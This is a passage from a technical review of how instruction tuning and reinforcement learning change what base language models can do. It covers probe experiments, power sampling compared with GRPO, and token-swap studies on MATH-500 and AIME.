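The probes were perfect on the negated statements, but OLMo 2's answers reflected the information poorly and Apertus's answers tended to be the wrong way round. Instruction tuning fixed both problems. It made little difference on the statements about various facts, where the base models' answers were already nearly as accurate as the probes.

Changing the decoder could not have made this repair. Both base models answered "False" almost every time, and a fixed bonus for "True" would correct that bias. But the bonus would raise every statement's score equally, so it would not separate true statements from false ones. The fault lies in how the weights turn the model's knowledge into an answer. The models did have the knowledge, since a probe could not have learned where hundreds of cities are from the labels of other cities.

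The perfect probe scores do not prove that the base models understood the negation. Every statement in the set contains "not", so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the result. A probe trained on the same statements without "not" labeled most of the negated ones incorrectly, which suggests that the word did not affect the base models' internal signal for truth. The models' answers may have followed this signal, though Laubrock did not check this for individual statements.

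To find where the repair happens, Laubrock combined the lower layers of the base version with the upper layers of the tuned version. The answers remained good when 8 of the 32 layers came from the base version, but the repair was gone in both models when 16 did, so it depends on layers in the middle of the network. An edit to the output layer, like that of Chen and colleagues, leaves those layers unchanged.

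Laubrock also copied internal states from the tuned version into the base version. In Apertus, copying the states at the words after the statement, where the model forms its answer, reproduced nearly all of the repair by layer 10. In OLMo 2, copying the states at the statement itself reproduced 82% of the repair at layer 12. Tuning had also changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, so the fault was not only in the last steps towards an answer.

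The problem does not affect every base model. Those of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly.

Post-training can also make a model use its knowledge less well. Laubrock asked six models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and the answers were worse on average after post-training.

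Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. Adding the labelled examples raised the model's chance of ranking an AI-written newspaper text above a human one from 48% to 94%. For short chat messages, it lowered that chance from 51% to 34%, because the features that mark AI writing in news do not mark it in chats.

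## Can sampling alone match reinforcement learning on reasoning problems?

Most of the evidence so far comes from open-ended requests. On problems with checkable answers, developers improve base models by reinforcement learning (RL). Some researchers suspect that this training mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, moving probability towards solutions that were already likely. If so, a decoder should be able to do the same with the base weights. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which brought base models close to RL-trained models on several benchmarks.

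### Sharpening whole texts

Power sampling draws a complete text x with a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p is the base model's probability and the power α is above 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time and rescales at every step. The two methods therefore give a possible next token different weights:

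power sampling: the sum, over all continuations, of p(token and continuation)^α

low temperature: (the sum, over all continuations, of p(token and continuation))^α

Karan and Du illustrate this with texts of two tokens, each either a or b. The text ab has a probability of 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa never occurs. These numbers add up to only 0.90, but the comparison depends only on their ratios. With α = 2, the weights for the first token are:

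| First token | Power sampling | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40² = 0.160 | 0.40² = 0.160 |
| b | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 | (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250 |

Power sampling starts with *a*, and so produces *ab*, the most probable text, 56% of the time. Low-temperature sampling produces *ab* only 39% of the time. Sampling without sharpening would produce it 44% of the time, so lowering the temperature makes the most probable text rarer.

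Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, showed that the two methods differ by a single look-ahead factor:

weight of a token = p(token | text so far)^α × the sum, over all continuations, of p(continuation | text so far and token)^α

Power sampling weights each possible next token by the product of two factors. The first factor alone gives low-temperature sampling. The second is large if a few continuations hold most of the probability and small if many share it. In the paper's example, a model adding 2 and 2 starts with a plan 40% of the time and guesses 60% of the time. The plan leads to the right answer in 95% of cases and guessing does in 55%, so pure sampling is right 71% of the time. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses the plan only 16.5% of the time and is right 74% of the time, while power sampling chooses it 55% of the time and is right 86% of the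 time.

The advantage depends on the planned solution having only one wording. If the model split the same probability equally between two wordings, power sampling would choose a plan only 13% of the time and be right 73% of the time. The method works best when the model has a single preferred way to write the correct solution, because splitting the probability among several wordings makes that solution less likely to be chosen.

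### Drawing a sample by rewriting

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, because that would require adding up the weights of all possible texts. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' weights. With α = 4, it works as follows:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block, again at 0.25.
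3. The sampler either keeps the new version or restores the old one.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block. This continues until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The probability of keeping the new version is

A = min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] ÷ [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

Here q(new | old) is the probability that a rewrite turns the old text into the new one. Low-temperature rewriting already favours some texts over others, and including q corrects for this.

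Most of this formula cancels because the rewriting temperature is 1/α. If both versions have the same length, each rewritten token leaves only one number, C, which is the sum of the next-token probabilities after raising each to the power α. C is close to 1 where one token has nearly all the probability, and close to 0 where the probability is spread over many tokens. The sampler divides the product of the C values for the new version by the product for the old one. It therefore favours versions in which the probability was concentrated on few tokens at each step.

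In the two-token example, C for the second token is 1 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*. The sampler always accepts a change from *b* to *a*, but accepts a change from *a* to *b* half the time. Low-temperature rewriting proposes *a* only 39% of the time, but over many rewrites this rule raises the share of *a* to the correct 56%.

Karan and Du calculate the cost in generated tokens, relative to ordinary sampling, as

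(rewrites per block × text length) ÷ (4 × block length) = (10 × 679) ÷ (4 × 192) = 8.84

The delay is longer than this suggests, because each rewrite has to wait for the decision on the previous one. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, found that Karan and Du's method took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. Karan and Du compare the number of tokens their method uses to one pass of GRPO training over an equally large set of problems, but power sampling needs the extra tokens again for every new question.

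### How close power sampling came

Karan and Du tested two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the more general Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they also trained both with GRPO on competition problems from the training part of MATH. The benchmarks were MATH-500, which is drawn from the same collection, HumanEval (164 programming tasks), GPQA (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions) and AlpacaEval. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the temperatures of the first two baselines as 1.0 and 0.25. All scores are percentages.

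| Model and benchmark | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AlpacaEval | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
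| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers 87% of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains from GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone recovers 67% with no extra compute, raising accuracy from 49.6% to 69.0%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling recovers 86% of the gain and a low temperature recovers 54%. Lowering the temperature, which every decoder already allows, therefore gives most of power sampling's improvement.

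Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The base scores are also doubtful. Both models have the same base scores on HumanEval and GPQA, although one specialises in mathematics. Karan and Du reported 32.9% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, but Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0%. Azizi and colleagues measured 76.2% with power sampling, a gain of about 12 points, compared with 29 in Karan and Du's results.

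Karan and Du report their largest gain, from 21.3% to 73.2% on HumanEval, for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. Azizi and colleagues measured 51.8% for the same model with ordinary sampling and 62.8% with power sampling. Differences in prompts or in how the graders extract the code may explain why the two papers' results differ so much.

AlpacaEval is the closest of the four benchmarks to ordinary assistant use, and the gains there are small. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 7.05% to 8.59%. The GRPO model scored 7.62%, but it was trained on mathematics, not to be an assistant. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a smaller model with instruction tuning, scored 14.82% with ordinary sampling. Power sampling closed only a fifth of the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and that score, even though Karan and Du used a different rewriting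 temperature, 0.5, because it worked better on AlpacaEval.

One advantage of power sampling over GRPO in these tests is that its repeated samples vary more. With 16 attempts per problem, Azizi and colleagues' version of power sampling solved about 98% of MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the GRPO model levelled off near 90%. Ji and colleagues drew eight answers per problem and found that 83.3% of the GRPO model's answers were duplicates, compared with 62.5% for their power sampler.

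### Faster samplers and simpler rivals

Several groups have since made power sampling much faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor directly. Their sampler takes eight likely candidates at each step, generates eight trial continuations of each, and uses the probabilities of those continuations to choose among the candidates. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the average time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

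Azizi and colleagues' sampler generates 64 texts in parallel. From time to time, it replaces texts in which the model was uncertain with copies of texts in which the model was confident. This takes 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. Guo and colleagues keep the rewriting procedure but concentrate it around tokens where the model is uncertain. In HumanEval answers, 56.7% of blocks contained no such token, so the sampler could skip rewriting them. Their method ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original.

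With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the three new samplers scored 75.8%, 76.1% and 75.8%, compared with 74.8% for the original sampler and 78.5% for GRPO. They eliminated most of the original sampler's computation but closed only about a third of its accuracy gap with GRPO.

A simpler method, Best-of-N, generates N complete texts and returns the one with the highest probability under the base model. It did clearly worse than power sampling in two of the studies. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Ji and colleagues measured 65.0% for Best-of-32 and 70.6% for the original power sampler. Azizi and colleagues measured 67.0% for Best-of-64 and 71.5% for their own sampler.

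Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, nevertheless conclude that simple selection reproduces most of the benefit. Their results for the same base model fit both views:

| Decoder | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Best-of-16, by average token log-probability | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Best-of-16 with selection every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 29.7% |
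| Azizi and colleagues' power sampler | 70.6% | 31.9% |

Selecting once at the end gives about half of the power sampler's gain on MATH-500. Keeping the four most probable partial texts every 64 tokens and replacing the rest with copies of them gives nearly all of the gain. On GPQA, all four methods score within three points of each other, or about five questions.

Talwar and colleagues also found that the samplers do not actually draw from the power distribution. When they ran the parallel sampler with 64 texts, about eight of them carried nearly all the weight after 64 tokens, and the final texts came from only six beginnings. The probabilities of its outputs hardly changed with α. As α increased, the rewriting sampler behaved more and more like a search that only moves to more probable texts. The accuracy gains are real, but they seem to come from selecting probable texts during writing,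 which doesn't require matching p^α exactly.

Ji and colleagues also tested majority voting, drawing 16 answers per problem and taking the most common final answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this scored 78.9%, higher than any power sampler and slightly above a single answer from the GRPO model. With Qwen2.5-7B it scored 67.0%, below power sampling. The comparison with GRPO is uneven, since voting can be used with an RL-trained model too. Still, the 78.9% score shows that the base weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B already make the right final answer the most likely one on most of these problems, even where a single sample often misses it.

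Power sampling and voting do not combine well. Suppose a model can produce three texts that reach the right answer, each with a probability of 20%, one text that reaches a wrong answer, with a probability of 30%, and many unlikely texts that share the remaining 10%. A vote over many ordinary samples will choose the right answer, by 60% to 30%. Power sampling with α = 4 raises the wrong text's probability to about 63%, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

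Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in practice. They drew eight answers per problem from three models, some of them already post-trained, and weighted the answers as power sampling with α = 4 would. The weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop, from 34.1% to 15.7%, was on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems where a single answer scored 21.5%. In one typical case, the probability of a correct text rose from 43% to 46%, but the right answer went from 13 points ahead of the strongest wrong answer to 7 points behind it.

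Their test reweights existing samples instead of running a power sampler. Each sample is weighted by its probability cubed, and two long texts can easily differ by 10 in log-probability, which makes their weights differ by a factor of about 10¹³. One of the eight texts will then usually have nearly all the weight in the vote, so the experiment is close to a test of Best-of-8.

### Newer models and harder problems

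Zhang and colleagues repeated Karan and Du's procedure on three other models, with α = 4 and ten rewrites per block, and added problems from AIME. For ordinary sampling, they used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They limited texts to 8,192 tokens.

| Benchmark and base model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.80% | 71.10% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
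| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.60% | 75.98% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.80% | 46.15% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.67% | 10.00% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.33% | 20.83% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 17.7%, 19.2% and 26.7% of the RL gain. With Qwen3-4B, its improvement came from solving the same problems more reliably rather than from solving a wider range of them. In eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and ordinary sampling solved 408.

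On AIME, power sampling clearly beat ordinary sampling in only one of the four tests, and in that test it only matched greedy decoding. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Restricting the rewrites to places where the base and RL-trained models were likely to disagree did not help.

### Why the results disagree

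The baseline temperature accounts for part of the difference. Karan and Du used a baseline temperature of 1, which is unusually bad for these base models, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6 with truncation. The next table splits the gap to the RL-trained model on MATH-500 into steps, in percentage points. The lower temperature is 0.25 in the first two rows and 0.6 in the others.

| Base model | Study | From temperature 1 to the lower temperature | From there to power sampling | From there to the RL-trained model |
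|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Karan and Du | 19.4 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Karan and Du | 13.0 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Zhang and colleagues | not measured | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhang and colleagues | not measured | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Zhang and colleagues | not measured | 3.5 | 9.6 |

Without the first step, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of the remaining gain in Karan and Du's experiments, instead of 87% and 86%. These shares are still far above the 18% to 27% in Zhang and colleagues' models, where power sampling added less and reinforcement learning added more.

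Models also respond differently to sharpening. Ji and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Math-7B, which scored 36.2% on MATH-500 at a temperature of 1, 36.6% at 0.25 and 49.2% after GRPO. The low temperature recovered only 3% of the gain from GRPO, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, the original power sampler recovered 48% and Ji and colleagues' version 78%. On the GRPO model, whose distribution was already sharp, their power sampler raised accuracy by only one point, and the low temperature reduced it to 41.2%.

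The two RL-trained models used for comparison also differ in how much training lengthened their answers. Karan and Du's GRPO training lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 only slightly, from 600 to 671 tokens, and power sampling produced 679. Zhang and colleagues' RL-trained Qwen3-4B produced 6,504 tokens per AIME response, twice as many as its base model. A decoder that favours probable texts is unlikely to reproduce that increase. If each token has a probability of 90%, adding 3,000 tokens makes a text about 10¹³⁷ times less probable, before the sampler raises that probability to a power.

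The difficulty of the problems matters too. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, proved how the chance P of a correct answer to a given problem changes with the power:

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ

Here δ is the average log-probability of correct texts minus that of incorrect texts, both averaged over the sharpened distribution. Sharpening helps if δ is positive and hurts if it is negative. With δ = 0.4, increasing α by 0.1 adds one percentage point to P when P = 50% and about a third of a point when P = 10%.

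Qwen3-4B solves roughly 10% of AIME problems, so there is less room for improvement on a typical problem, and the model is more likely to assign the highest probability to a wrong approach. This would explain the lack of a consistent gain, although it is an inference from the formula, not a measurement of δ on AIME. Even on easier problems, the best power varies. Xiao and colleagues tried powers from 1 to 16 on 20 problems from MATH-500. One problem needed a power of 16 for its best accuracy, while another reached 100% at 2. Using α = 4 for all of them lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points compared with using the best power for each.

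The acceptance rule probably explains the increase in repetition. Once a text enters a loop, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step, so C stays close to 1. A rewrite that continues the reasoning includes less predictable steps, where C is lower. The sampler will therefore tend to accept rewrites that enter a loop and reject rewrites that leave one. Long AIME responses give it more opportunities to do so.

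### Why power sampling usually avoids degenerate texts

The most probable text under a base model is often empty or repetitive, yet decoders that favour probable texts improve its mathematics. Arithmetic suggests that a power of 4 is not moderate enough to stay clear of the mode. The empty reply in the earlier smoothing example has a probability of one in five million. If the most probable correct solution has 600 tokens with an average probability of 95% each, its probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which makes it far less likely than the empty reply.

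At α = 4, power sampling weights each reply by the fourth power of its probability, which gives the empty reply a weight of 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷. No solution has a probability above 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the solutions' probabilities sum to at most 1, so their combined weight cannot exceed (4.3 × 10⁻¹⁴)³, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴¹. Exact power sampling would therefore return the empty reply almost every time.

Talwar and colleagues saw a version of this. When they trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model to match the power distribution more closely than any sampler does, it collapsed into overly short answers. The instruction-tuned version did not, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.1% to 78.4%. They attribute the difference to instruction tuning having given that version a strong tendency to write answers of a reasonable length.

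The practical samplers avoid the collapse because they search so little. Every rewrite comes from the base model at a temperature of 0.25, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. An immediate end-of-sequence token with a probability of one in five million becomes so rare that the sampler would effectively never propose it in ten rewrites per block. Beam search with many beams does find texts that end immediately, because it compares far more candidates.

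Writing in blocks also helps because, until the answer ends, the old and new versions both stop at the end of the same block, so the sampler compares texts of equal length. Stahlberg and Byrne's translation model likewise gave good results under exact search once they fixed the length of the translation.

This protection is incomplete. In *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the original implementation can shorten a text but not lengthen it again, because once a rewrite ends early, later rewrites cannot go past the new endpoint. Their version always allows rewriting up to a fixed limit. It also runs several samplers with different powers in parallel and lets them exchange texts, so that the higher-power samplers can use what the lower-power ones find by exploring. The flaw evidently did little damage in Karan and Du's MATH-500 test, where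 power sampling produced slightly longer answers than ordinary sampling.

Stronger sharpening eventually reduces accuracy. Ji and colleagues got their best results with powers of 4 and 5 and worse ones with 8. When Azizi and colleagues applied the full power from the start, their sampler settled on a few texts too early. Raising the power gradually over the first 100 tokens instead improved their MATH-500 score by 2.2 points.

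On checkable problems, this kind of sharpening can make solutions bland and predictable without lowering the score, because the score depends only on the final answer or on whether a program passes its tests. Sharpening helps when the more probable texts that the sampler can reach are also more often right, as they are for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500.

Readers of open-ended writing judge the text itself, so predictable wording and repetition count against it. Probability is also spread across many good replies to an open request, as in Yoshida and colleagues' noise argument, so raising probabilities to a power favours the few stock replies over the rest. Sampling Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.25 raised its MATH-500 score by 13 points but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 7.05% to 5.29%.

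## How many tokens separate a base model from its RL-trained version?

Power sampling reweights whole texts, and on AIME it recovered little of the gain from reinforcement learning. Other researchers have compared base models with their RL-trained versions one token at a time. Both models usually give the highest probability to the same next token. Where they differ, a researcher can change that one token, let the base model continue, and measure how much of the gain is recovered. The first difference is often at the start of the answer.

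### Two tokens at the start

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of every response and let the base model write the rest. For AI2's Olmo-3-7B, the first token is a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second is "Okay". This opening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42.2% to 77.9%, compared with 75.0% for the version AI2 trained by RL from the same base model. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72.2% to 86.6%, compared with 86.8% for an RL-trained version. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 throughout, so the gains do not come from a badly chosen baseline temperature.

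The full stop makes sense in light of the prompt, which ends with a reminder to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:" and has no final full stop. Most of the base model's responses begin by completing that sentence. What comes next makes a large difference, as 2,000 responses without a fixed opening show:

| Start of the response | Share of responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
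| Full stop and single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

After the blank line, the model wrote "Okay" 95% of the time. After the single line break, it often wrote "Answer" or "Problem". Responses starting with "Answer" were right only 14% of the time, and those starting with "Problem" only 1%. In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the task is to find the total number of students. When the model started with "Answer", it immediately gave 1002. When it started with "Okay", it worked through the fractions and reached the correct total, 1251.

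On the 340 problems where the model used both kinds of opening, responses with the blank line were right 47 percentage points more often than the others, so the gap is not only due to easier problems getting the better opening more often. Greedy decoding would tend to lower accuracy, because the single line break is the more probable first token, at 38% on average against 24% for the blank line.

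### Finding an opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues did not need to know the right answers to choose these openings. Their search works as follows:

1. Beam search finds the 20 most probable openings of one or two tokens, averaged over 30 training problems.
2. The base model writes 16 responses to each problem after each opening.
3. For each opening, the researchers calculate the entropy of the final answers. It is 0 bits if all 16 agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers.
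4. They select the opening with the lowest average entropy, excluding any that leaves many more responses without a final answer.

Olmo's answers had an entropy of 0.44 bits with the selected opening and 1.46 bits with none. A model can consistently give the same wrong answer, so the researchers also tested 500 openings on MATH-500. The selected one ranked eighth, 1.1 points below the best. Ten random openings scored between 27.0% and 47.1%, compared with 41.5% for no fixed opening, so using an arbitrary opening does not reliably raise the score.

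The opening also lengthened Olmo's responses from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average, so the extra computation alone may have helped the model. However, some other openings led to responses about twice as long as those with "Okay" and scored below no opening. The researchers also cut every response off at the same length and graded what was left. The "Okay" responses scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards, and reached the RL-trained model's accuracy with about half the tokens. Without the opening, it took a majority vote over nine responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one response with it.

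### What reinforcement learning does to the opening

When Wang and colleagues trained the two base models with GRPO, the probability of the selected opening rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the base and RL-trained models' next-token distributions differed most at the first two positions and much less after that.

The researchers then had one Olmo model start each response and the other finish it:

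| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |

The second row probably understates the RL-trained model's performance. An "opening" includes everything up to the first blank line plus the next two tokens, so the base model's opening may already contain a complete wrong answer. The third row is stronger evidence. In 99% of the RL-trained model's responses, the first blank line was followed by "Okay", and from there the base model did at least as well as the RL-trained one.

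The same fix can also be made in the weights. The researchers used ten prompts to calculate a change to one matrix in each model's last layer that raised the probability of the opening to 95%. Accuracy came close to what the fixed opening had achieved, and the models' predictions of ordinary web text barely changed. The 36 points that Olmo gains on MATH-500 can therefore be attributed to either decoding or weights, depending on where the fix is made.

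Reinforcement learning may also improve the opening for only one kind of prompt. The RL-trained Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training and 54.3% with another prompt. Adding the fixed opening to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. Some of the apparent lack of ability can therefore reappear after RL when the prompt changes.

Other base models gain less from a chosen opening. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most three points, and "Okay" lowered its score. No opening helped Llama-3.1-8B, and 94% of its responses to the first prompt had no recognisable answer. Opening with "Okay" helps Olmo because of associations in its training data, which the next section examines.

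### Taking the RL-trained model's token where the two disagree

Zhang and colleagues compared opening tokens with later ones on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Their base model, Qwen3-4B, had a pass@1 of 10.00%, and its RL-trained version had 19.32%. The main test used the two-model decoder described earlier, which inserts the RL-trained model's most probable token wherever it differs from the base model's.

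| Change to the base model's decoding | pass@1 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | – |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% |
| Start with "Alright", then take the base model's first choice at each disagreement | 14.74% | 51% |
| Take the RL-trained model's first choice at each disagreement | 18.44% | 90.5% |

The decoder took about 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model, or roughly 250 per response. These tokens changed far more than 4% of the text, because the base model had to continue from each of them. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the average for the base model alone.

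Every response from this decoder started with "Alright". The word replaced "To" in most cases and "Assistant" in 43%, where the base model seems to have been continuing the chat format instead of answering. The 35% for this word alone is uncertain because adding a comma and "I" halved it, and the base model's score varies between runs.

At each disagreement, replacement both stops the sampling and takes the token from a different model. The fourth row of the table separates these two effects. Using the base model's own most likely token added 1.5 points to the score with "Alright", while using the RL-trained model's token added 5.2. Most of the later benefit therefore comes from the RL-trained model's choice of tokens.

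Few of these tokens look like reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems the base model had failed to solve in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 token replacements in these responses, 74.7% changed ordinary content words, often to a paraphrase, 2.2% changed numbers, and 2.1% were openings or pauses such as "Wait".

A single word like "Wait" can still change the final answer. One problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation has two families of solutions, with 51 and 67 pairs, and the response added them to get 118. The base model would have written a new section heading next, but the RL-trained model's choice was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check that followed, which found that both families include (0, 0) and corrected the total to 117.

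Inserting such words by rule does not reproduce the benefit, because a fixed rule interrupts sound reasoning as readily as faulty reasoning. When the researchers forced "Wait" in place of a section heading after a formula, pass@1 fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. A second rule, which inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, scored 6.25%. All 282 responses in which the second rule inserted "Wait" at least six times were wrong, although the RL-trained model uses the word between five and six times per response.

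### Why the opening recovers less in one study

The opening closed the whole gap for Olmo on MATH-500 and about a third of it for Qwen3-4B on AIME. More results from the two studies narrow down the reasons:

| Study and base model | Benchmark | Base | With opening | RL-trained | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Olmo-3-7B | MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| Wang, Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |
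| Wang, Olmo-3-7B | AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Wang, Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 121% |
| Wang, Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 7.6% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 96% |
| Wang, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 54.9% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 81% |
| Zhang, Qwen3-4B | AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 35% |

Problem difficulty explains part of the difference. Olmo's opening recovers about half of the gain on AIME, where a solution can go wrong in more places after a good start. But Qwen3-14B's opening recovers roughly the full gain on the same problems, so difficulty cannot be the only reason.

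The rate also depends on how much RL training improved the model. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen models for 300 steps on 7,500 problems, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. Their RL-trained Qwen3-4B scored 14.8% on AIME 2024 and 11.2% on AIME 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model for longer on a different set of problems, and their model scored 23.1% and 22.9%. An opening that improved the base model's score by the same amount would therefore account for a smaller share of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' model.

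The two studies also started from different baselines. Qwen3-4B scored 71.1% on MATH-500 without a fixed opening in Zhang and colleagues' tests, about the same as the 71.5% it scored with one in Wang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues presented the problems as chat messages, which may already have provided some of the benefit of a fixed opening. They also chose "Alright" because the RL-trained model tends to begin with it, instead of searching for the best opening. Wang and colleagues searched 20 candidates, which did not include "Alright", and selected "To determine" for Qwen3-4B. A different opening might therefore recover more than 35%.

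Wang and colleagues allowed 31,744 tokens per response, and Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192. A short limit could cut off the long reasoning that a good opening triggers, since Olmo's responses beginning with "Okay" averaged 6,700 tokens even on the easier MATH-500. But a short limit also restricts the RL-trained model, and neither team tested the same opening under both limits, so the effect of the token limit on the recovery rate is unknown.

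### Swapping tokens in both directions

Zhang and colleagues only moved tokens from the RL-trained model into the base model's text. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also did the reverse. They used Qwen2.5-32B and two RL-trained versions of it: SimpleRL, trained with GRPO, and the stronger DAPO, whose training method allows larger changes to the model. One model writes the text. Wherever the two models' next-token distributions differ by more than a threshold, the decoder samples the token from the other model. After a fixed number of swaps, the first model finishes the text alone.

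These are the approximate numbers of swaps needed on AIME 2024 to raise the base model to the RL-trained model's level, or to bring the RL-trained model down to the base model's:

| Swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into SimpleRL text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
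| DAPO tokens into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Unsurprisingly, a decoder that takes the other model's token wherever the two differ noticeably behaves much like that model. The intermediate results are more informative. Accuracy rose or fell steadily as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was responsible for the gain. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect.

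The reverse test shows that the RL-trained models also depend on these choices. They could not recover from a few dozen base-model tokens, although most of those tokens were plausible in context. The stronger DAPO model needed far more swaps in both directions. As in the comparison of openings above, a handful of tokens accounts for less of the difference when the RL-trained model has gained more.

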